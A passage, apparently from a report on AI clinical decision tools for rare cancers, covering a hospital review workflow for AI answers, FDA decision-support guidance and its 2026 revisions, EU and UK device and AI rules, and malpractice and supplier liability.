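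A hospital with access to both versions of OpenEvidence could run this test itself. To detect a shift as large as the one in the study, with the usual 5% error risk and 80% power, it would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.350 × 0.650 + 0.476 × 0.524) ÷ (0.476 − 0.350)² ≈ 236

independent questions for each version. That would test the model but not the doctor, who could still remember the advertised name when she writes the order.

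### One patient's review

For the oncologist's patient, a workable review could look like this. The times are rough estimates and will vary between hospitals.

| Step | Staff time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist completes a case form and attaches the tool's answer | 15 minutes | None |
| Pathologist checks the diagnosis and genetic results | 10 minutes | Same day if the results exist |
| Librarian runs a dated search | 2 hours | One or two working days |
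| Six specialists, including one from a reference centre, discuss the case for 10 minutes | 1 hour in total | Up to a week |
| Pharmacist checks the order | 20 minutes | Same day |

The form should have compulsory fields for the subtype, genetic results, earlier drugs and doses, heart function, other illnesses and current medicines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* recommends compulsory fields for tumour boards that use AI. When the oncologist fills in the form, she notices that she doesn't know whether the tumour has a BRAF mutation.

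The pathologist spends ten minutes checking the laboratory report and finds an EWSR1 fusion and no BRAF V600 mutation. This removes the reason for giving vemurafenib, so the librarian can spend her two hours on other treatments and open trials. The specialists then compare what she found with the patient's record. If they choose a drug, the pharmacist checks the dose before the patient receives it. The librarian can also set up an automatic alert for new papers, and the oncologist records the result of the next scan.

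The review takes 3 hours and 45 minutes of staff time. If the genetic results already exist, it is finished in about a week. If they don't, a test for one mutation may add several days, and broader testing can take weeks.

Hospitals should reserve the full review process for answers that would change the treatment of a rare cancer and that no current guideline covers. Questions about common side effects, for example, don't need a librarian's review. Reviewing every answer this way would defeat the purpose of a tool that answers in five seconds. A doctor who asks 43 questions a month, about the average for younger OpenEvidence users, would generate more than 160 hours of review.

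Those few patients would spend much of the week waiting anyway, for a board meeting or an insurer's approval. The tool's speed still helps, because the oncologist can contact the reference centre on the first day with a list of possible drugs and trials. If the tumour is pressing on the spinal cord, the oncologist can't wait a week, so she should phone the centre, have the pharmacist check the order, and leave the librarian's search until after treatment has started.

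A small hospital may have no librarian or tumour board, but its oncologist can still check the laboratory report, call a reference centre and ask a pharmacist to review the order. Together, these checks might take an hour. If she has time for only one before choosing a drug, she should call the centre, because its specialists are the most likely to question both the evidence and the diagnosis.

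## Regulation and legal responsibility

A hospital that can't test an AI tool properly has to trust the supplier, unless a regulator has made the supplier prove that the tool works. In the United States, the FDA can require that proof only for software that is legally a medical device. Whether an oncologist's tool qualifies depends on what data it uses, what form its advice takes and how well it explains the basis for that advice.

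### Four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if the software meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

| To avoid being a device, the software must | A tool that reads a rare-cancer case and recommends a drug with citations |
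|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings and gene sequences | Passes if it reads the written reports, fails if it reads the scan or the sequencing file |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes for patient records, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies |
| 3. Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Passes if it lists options, but normally fails if it gives one drug as the answer |
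| 4. Enable the professional to independently review the basis of the advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Depends on what the tool shows her and how urgent the decision is |

Under the first criterion, whether software counts as a device can depend on how it receives a mutation. The FDA doesn't treat software as a device if a doctor types in the result of an authorised EGFR test for lung cancer and gets a list of matching approved drugs, provided the software also meets the fourth criterion. It does treat software as a device if it recommends approved drugs after reading the patient's variant file, which lists the genetic changes that the sequencing machine's software found. An oncologist who types "EWSR1 fusion, no BRAF V600 mutation" is therefore probably using unregulated software, but the same tool would become a device if her hospital connected it directly to its sequencing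 files. The distinction makes some sense, because interpreting raw variants is harder than looking up a named mutation and can go wrong in more ways.

For the second criterion, the FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies and information independently verified as accurate and "not omitting material information". A published series of 11 patients presumably qualifies, but a conference abstract on nine patients is more doubtful. An answer that cites the first olaratumab trial but not ANNOUNCE clearly omits material information. However, whether software is legally a device depends on its intended use, so one incomplete answer wouldn't by itself make the tool a device.

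The third criterion allows a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". It also covers only advice to professionals. A version of the same tool for patients would be a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

One of the FDA's examples is close to what the oncologist needs. The software searches a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer. It meets the fourth criterion because the doctor can see how the studies were selected, the full reports, and each study's number of patients, outcome, comparison group and whether it was randomised. She can also see which studies most closely match her patient and the warnings on each drug's label. With that display, an oncologist considering vemurafenib would see that the evidence in clear-cell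 sarcoma came from a single patient with a BRAF mutation.

In a related example, software that ranks depression treatments is a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies or identify the closest ones. Literature-search tools often link to paywalled papers, which an oncologist can't read in full if her hospital has no subscription. It is unclear whether a link to the abstract would satisfy the FDA.

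The drugs in the chemotherapy example are all approved for the patient's type of cancer. Doctors treating rare cancers often have to prescribe drugs outside their approved uses, and none of the FDA's examples covers software that recommends doing so. The agency does accept software that matches a patient's information to published papers on related topics. A cautious developer could therefore show the oncologist the evidence on a drug not approved for the patient's cancer without recommending it.

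### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation of AI, though the guidance barely mentions AI. On 29 January, the FDA replaced the guidance with a version containing a minor correction.

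The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave one specific solution instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules (known as enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the result for developers is the same as if the criterion had changed, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

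The National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Developers will find this hard to show for a rare cancer. When 21 sarcoma centres propose 18 plans for one patient, no developer can credibly claim that only one plan is appropriate. In an example about heart disease, the FDA also withholds enforcement discretion if the software uses genetic variants without "established relevance" to the recommendation. Many of the gene fusions in rare tumours don't yet have established relevance.

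Lawyers disagree about how the FDA's guidance on automation bias and time pressure has changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* presents the FDA as retreating on both, which would free more software from regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's approach to urgent decisions has not changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the reference to automation bias was moved.

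The text supports Covington and Cooley. The FDA moved the discussion from its explanation of the third criterion to that of the fourth, where it warns that automation bias can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or miss something the system didn't prompt. It also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

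The confusion is understandable, because the 6 January version still mentioned time pressure once under the third criterion. A National Law Review article described this as a possible oversight, and the 29 January correction deleted such leftover references. Several examples at the end of the guidance still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

The fourth criterion depends on how urgent the decision is, not how fast the tool answers. An oncologist choosing the next drug for a slowly growing sarcoma has days to read the sources, but she doesn't have that time if the tumour is pressing on the spinal cord. A general search tool can be used in both situations, and the FDA would look at which use the supplier intends. Covington says the agency still hasn't defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

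The FDA also now expects suppliers to explain less. They can summarise their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most important information first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because the 2022 expectations seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. The new wording could suit a company like OpenEvidence, which discloses little about its search method.

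Suppliers are still expected to describe their data, report how they validated the software, and identify groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable. Guidelines should carry a date or version, and the output should show the doctor when patient information is missing. If suppliers met these expectations, one that had never tested its tool on clear-cell sarcoma would disclose that, and the tool would alert the oncologist to a missing BRAF result.

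### Can a general oncologist review the basis?

The fourth criterion depends on the doctor being able to judge the evidence herself. In its chemotherapy example, the FDA expects the intended user to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. A general oncologist can read a trial report and recognise a weak design, but she may not know a rare sarcoma well enough to notice that a trial is missing or that the evidence comes from the wrong subtype.

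Critics can therefore argue that the exclusion is hardest to justify when doctors most need help, because they know little about the disease. When the FDA considers automation bias, it weighs the level of automation and the time available, but not how well the doctor knows the disease. In trials, physicians often followed deliberately wrong advice even when they had time and AI training, which suggests that this omission matters. The statute makes the omission harder to fix, because it requires only that the software be *intended* to enable independent review.

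A supplier could label its tool for sarcoma specialists only, which would make the claim of independent review more believable. But specialists need it least, and general oncologists would probably use it anyway.

Supporters of lighter rules can reply that stricter ones might remove the tools from doctors who have no specialist to call. Approval costs money, and a supplier may decide that a small group of patients or a small country isn't worth it. The outcome depends on how much good and harm the tools do. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a tool leads to better treatment for 9 and worse treatment for 3, a net gain of 6. A stricter rule halves the harm but causes suppliers to leave a third of the market. The net gain is then

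⅔ × (9 − 1.5) = 5

so the rule does slightly more harm than good. If the tool had instead led to worse treatment for 6 patients, the net gain would be 3 without the rule and ⅔ × (9 − 3) = 4 with it. All these figures are invented, and they treat a better and a worse treatment as equally important. Nobody has measured the real ones for rare cancers, which is why each side can sound convincing.

A rule between these positions would require a specific test instead of full approval. The FDA already notes that developers may need usability testing to check whether their software meets the fourth criterion. For a tool that answers questions about rare cancers, the test should check whether general oncologists can spot cited evidence that is outdated, incomplete or from the wrong subtype. If they can't do so from what the tool shows, the supplier has little basis for claiming that they can review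 the tool's advice independently.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. The agency stresses on the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper contains 26 questions, and comments are due by 19 October. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

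Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper sorts functions by their independence and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information without directing anyone to act. The levels above that are, in order, giving advice that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Consequences run from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on adjusting a patient's insulin is high risk, although both are only information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

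A recommendation to give one drug for an advanced sarcoma would rank high for consequences, because a mistake could be fatal, and in the middle for independence, because it directs action. Innolitics reports that the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding advice to talk to a doctor wouldn't lower the ranking.

Tools for patients may need stricter controls because people with little expertise are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The same reasoning partly applies to a general oncologist treating her first case of clear-cell sarcoma. If the FDA turns its paper into guidance, it could place tools higher on the scale when their users are unlikely to know the disease.

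The FDA is considering testing these devices in a way modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability, including whether its answers change when a question is rephrased. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. The supplier would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, from past patient records to a prospective study, which not every device would need.

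For questions with no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or a "median clinician". Neither works well for a rare cancer, because sarcoma panels often don't reach a consensus and the median oncologist has never treated clear-cell sarcoma. A tool could do better than that oncologist and still give poor advice.

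The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppliers would repeat the standard tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for changes in performance. Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices cleared and would gain from a lighter process, strongly favours this trade because testing before sale captures only one version of a product. The argument is reasonable for common diseases, but a random sample of answers might include none about a rare cancer such as chordoma, so suppliers would have to select such answers deliberately.

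Regulators have little experience with such products. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. That design keeps the language model from making up a treatment, but many rare sarcomas have no agreed protocol.

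The paper applies only to medical devices. If a literature-search tool meets the four criteria, the FDA can't require any of these tests, no matter how high the tool would rank for risk. Even for devices, the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. A database that only retrieves papers matching a search term is generally not a device, but a tool that reads a patient's case and recommends a drug is much more likely to be one.

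The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, assigns software to a risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that recommends drugs for advanced sarcoma could plausibly be in class IIb or III. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the device rules, including those for software.

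Under the EU's AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. Its supplier must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence and training, so sign-off by just any doctor may not be enough.

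These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems in other areas, such as recruitment, have until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both deadlines. The Commission's 2025 proposal on medical devices would go further by removing AI in these devices from the direct scope of most high-risk duties.

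The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, still relies largely on regulations from 2002. Under those rules, suppliers can place much decision-support software in the lowest class and declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA has planned stricter classification for years, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

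OpenEvidence left the UK and EU markets in spring 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* traces the news to a report of 28 April. In a notice reproduced in the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence*, the company attributes its withdrawal to "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and names the EU AI Act "among other rules". The notice doesn't identify any requirement that the company couldn't meet.

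The AI Act explains at most part of OpenEvidence's departure. When the company left, the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were more than a year away, and the Act didn't cover Britain. The Medical Device Regulation was already in force in the EU, and the company might have needed a notified body there for a tool it regarded as an unregulated search product in America. This is an inference, since OpenEvidence hasn't said so. Telecare Aware suggests that British guidance has followed the European approach closely enough to put the company off.

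The withdrawal partly supports the warning that regulation can take away help. It doesn't show that European patients did worse, because their doctors can use other AI tools and may have better access to a sarcoma network. But a doctor who uses a general chatbot instead could be worse off than with a regulated search tool.

### Following or ignoring the tool

If a patient is harmed, the first legal claim will usually be against the doctor or hospital. In an American malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances, and an AI recommendation doesn't determine it.

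Suppose the oncologist gives vemurafenib on the tool's advice without checking for a BRAF mutation, and the patient dies of a heart rhythm problem. The tool's citation would be a weak defence, because a careful oncologist would have checked which patients the trial enrolled. If she had rejected the advice because the patient had no BRAF mutation, she would have a good defence even if the tumour kept growing.

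Doctors can also face legal risk if they ignore good advice. If an AI tool warned that regulators had withdrawn a drug and a doctor prescribed it anyway, the stored answer would be strong evidence against her. Doctors therefore need to record why they reject an important recommendation, as well as why they accept one.

Jurors may not judge doctors the way the formal rule does. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, they did not judge doctors who rejected it and gave standard care less harshly than those who accepted it. Participants read only short scenarios, without lawyers, experts or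 deliberation, so the results are a rough guide to real trials.

Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and, in many places, for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising equipment. A hospital would have a weak defence if it had received three reports that a tool it bought confused two types of sarcoma and had done nothing. Professional guidance that calls for human accountability doesn't prevent a court from holding the hospital responsible as well as the doctor.

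### When no guideline exists

Guidelines help courts because experts can compare what the doctor did with what a professional body recommended. Without a guideline, each side relies more on its own experts. Under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support her. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Some American states have a similar rule for treatments that a respectable minority of doctors support.

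When sarcoma centres disagree as much as they did in the ring trial, a lawyer could probably find reputable experts to defend several different plans. The choice of drug may matter less in court than how the doctor reached it. She would be in a much stronger position if she had confirmed the diagnosis, checked the mutation, called a reference centre and explained to the patient how weak the evidence was. Explaining this to the patient also has a legal basis in Britain, where the Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. An AI tool might find an alternative that the doctor should at least mention.

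Patients with advanced rare cancers also have difficulty proving causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing a lymphoma had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Massachusetts's highest court, however, allowed damages in proportion to the lost chance in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a stomach cancer case.

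Suppose an outdated AI answer leads to a treatment that gives a patient a 20% chance of surviving two years, when the right drug would have given 35%. Under the English rule, the claim for the death would probably fail. Under the Massachusetts rule, if full damages were $1 million, the family could receive

(0.35 − 0.20) × $1,000,000 = $150,000

A legal system that rejects such claims gives doctors and suppliers little financial reason to prevent these AI errors in rare cancer care.

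### Suppliers and their terms

Claims against the supplier are harder to predict. Courts have traditionally protected publishers of information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court ruled that a publisher wasn't liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom guide. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

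A literature-search tool resembles a publication in some ways, but it also selects evidence and writes new advice for one patient. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed past an early stage. None of these cases involved a clinical AI tool, so they are a better guide to the arguments a court would hear than to how it would rule.

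A supplier can also argue that the doctor was supposed to check the tool's answer. To stay outside American device regulation, the supplier has to intend that doctors can review the tool's sources and won't rely primarily on its answer. It can make the same claim in court when a doctor did rely on the answer. The exclusion that spares the supplier from testing may therefore help move responsibility to the oncologist, who is least able to carry it when the cancer is rare. Regulation can protect suppliers too, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. Suppliers of unregulated tools don't have that protection.

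Software suppliers typically state in their terms that answers are for information only and don't replace professional judgement. They often offer no guarantee of accuracy, make the user responsible for decisions, and cap the damages they will pay. If a contract caps damages at the fees paid, a doctor using a free tool could recover nothing. Before buying a tool, a hospital should try to negotiate a higher cap and a promise that the supplier will cover claims caused by defects.

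Such terms bind the hospital or doctor who accepted them. The patient usually hasn't agreed to them, so a disclaimer alone can't defeat a claim that the law lets the patient bring directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this explicit for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and bars suppliers from excluding liability to injured people by contract. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

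The directive still doesn't treat pure information as a product. A supplier could therefore argue that its software worked properly and only the text it displayed was wrong. That argument is weaker when the software itself selected the evidence and wrote the recommendation than when a newspaper printed a columnist's mistake.
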